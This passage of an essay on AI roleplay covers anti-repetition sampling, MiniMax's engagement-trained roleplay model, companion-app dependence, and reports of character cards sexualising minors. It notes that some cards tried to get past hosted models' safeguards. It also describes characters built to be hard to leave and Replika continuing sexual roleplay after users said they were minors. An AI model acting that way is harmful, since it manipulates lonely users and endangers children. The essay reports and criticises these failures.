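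Neither method can stop a model from using the same phrase once in every story. DRY checks only the current text, and the obvious choices that XTC removes aren't necessarily the overused ones. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) began by comparing how often words and phrases appeared in human writing and in 2,000 pieces that models wrote from Reddit writing prompts. In stories by Google's Gemma 3 12B, the name Elara was 85,513 times as common as in human text, and combinations of "heart", "hammered" and "ribs" were 1,192 times as common. The first figure is so large partly because people hardly ever use the name, so it doesn't show how many of the stories contained an Elara.

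Once the model has written a banned phrase, their sampling method goes back to where the phrase began, makes its first token less likely and tries again. It multiplies the token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength that the user chooses. A strength of 0.1 makes the token ten times less likely, and a strength of 1 makes it ten billion times less likely. A mild setting can discourage the word "tapestry" and still allow it in an essay about tapestries.

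In tests by Paech and colleagues, this removed all the banned phrases and slightly improved the writing, according to a judge model. It also made generation 69% to 96% slower, so they used the corrections as training data instead, with a method that adjusts only the token where a banned phrase would start. The fine-tuned Gemma used 83% to 92% fewer of the phrases, and its writing quality stayed within about 1% of the original's.

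This is one of the clearest cases of a roleplayers' complaint becoming something a developer could use. People noticed the phrases while reading, researchers counted them, and anyone can now use the published code to train them out of a model. But a developer has to choose to do so, and the original Gemma 3 still uses the name Elara.

### Learning from the users of an app

MiniMax, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, has put unusual effort into roleplay because it also runs a character-chat app, known as Talkie or Xingye. In an account of its roleplay model M2-her, MiniMax explains that it is easier to say what makes a reply wrong than what makes it good, so its test counts errors. These include repetition, breaking character, confusing who is who, and speaking for the user, and they are much like the complaints on the forums.

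In a test designed by MiniMax, models played both the character and the user for 100 turns, and most got worse after turn 20. MiniMax's own model, M2-her, came first overall but fifth for storytelling. The ranking needs outside confirmation because MiniMax's model won the company's own test, though MiniMax presumably would have left out the fifth-place result if it only wanted to promote the model.

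MiniMax also found that long-term users disliked switching models, even to a better one, because their character no longer sounded the same. Some members of r/LocalLLaMA likewise want models that never change.

The company learned all this mostly from how people used its app, including when they asked for a new version of a reply, so it didn't need anyone to file a report. Developers get no such evidence from models that people run locally, so those models may get better at roleplay mainly because of how people use hosted ones.

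### When immersion is the wrong goal

Training a persona on user feedback can make it worse for users. MiniMax trains M2-her on signals such as how long people stay and which replies they regenerate, and describes session length as a very good predictor of satisfaction. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) adds that its roleplay test scores correlate strongly with engagement. But if a character sulked whenever the user wanted to go to bed, and the user stayed another half hour to comfort it, the longer session would count in the character's favour. MiniMax filters its signals for bias and quality, and its test also measures how well a model balances emotional interaction with safety, but neither would necessarily catch a character that is hard to leave.

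Forum recommendations have the same weakness. A character that agrees with everything will annoy people who want a good rival, but a lonely user may love it. The qualities that make a character absorbing can also create dependence. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, cites research showing that people who readily see human qualities in a chatbot are more susceptible to addictive use. In the reviews it collected, users complained about characters that forgot things, which suggests that better memory would make the apps more satisfying and harder to give up.

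Roleplay also helps some people. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely on companion chatbots, quotes one user who found it easier to describe panic through a roleplay scene than to explain it directly to someone. The study also found that repeated roleplay could affect how users spoke, behaved and understood their own personalities, which is presumably good or bad depending on the character.

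The communities sometimes correct their own members. *Character Flaws* (López G., Siegel and McAweeney, 2025), a report for the network-analysis company Graphika, describes Reddit posts from August 2024 to January 2025 in which a few users worried that their characters had become sentient. Other users generally told them they were mistaken. Most of the report covers much worse behaviour.

### Characters that sexualise minors

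Graphika searched five popular character sites and found more than 10,000 chatbots that their makers had labelled as sexualised minors or that offered roleplay involving them. Nearly all were on one site for sharing character cards. Graphika also found characters that encouraged eating disorders or self-harm, often made by online groups that had existed long before chatbots. Hateful and violent extremist characters were rare, with no more than 50 on any site.

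These figures count characters, not conversations, and Graphika didn't talk to the sexualised ones. They also provide little information about open-weight models in particular. Some of the cards were advertised as working with hosted models such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, whose safeguards users tried to get past. Others could be downloaded for use with a local model. A card is only text, so the same card can work with either kind of model.

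Reddit users in these communities mostly agreed that minors shouldn't be on sites with explicit content. They disagreed about which fictional scenarios went too far, though some considered sexualised minors unacceptable. Contributors to the technology board of the anonymous forum 4chan showed little concern. A roleplay community can therefore be very good at noticing errors in a persona, such as a character forgetting its own name, but fail to report that the character has a harmful purpose.

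Children use these services too. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes Character.AI users aged 13 to 16, including a theatre-loving 14-year-old who created a troupe of unhinged travelling actors. Much of what they do is ordinary creative play. But in reviews of Replika, a hosted companion app, *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) found reports that sexual roleplay often continued after users had said they were minors. Only 23 reviews, or 2.9%, contained complaints about the roleplay feature, and the researchers couldn't check the reviewers' ages. Even so, continuing after a user says they are a minor is a serious failure, and a developer could test for it directly.

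Screening the cards isn't enough to prevent this. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) points out that a company can put a warning on a character's greeting but can't easily control where the conversation goes afterwards. A host can at least monitor the conversation, check ages and close accounts, but nobody can do that for a local model. There seem to be no good figures on how often people use local models for this kind of roleplay.

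Regulators can pressure hosts. After eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, questioned companion services about how they protected children, Character.AI and Nomi made or promised changes to their age checks, and Character.AI restricted open-ended chat. A card-sharing site chose to withdraw from Australia, but cards that Australians had already downloaded would still work with a local model.
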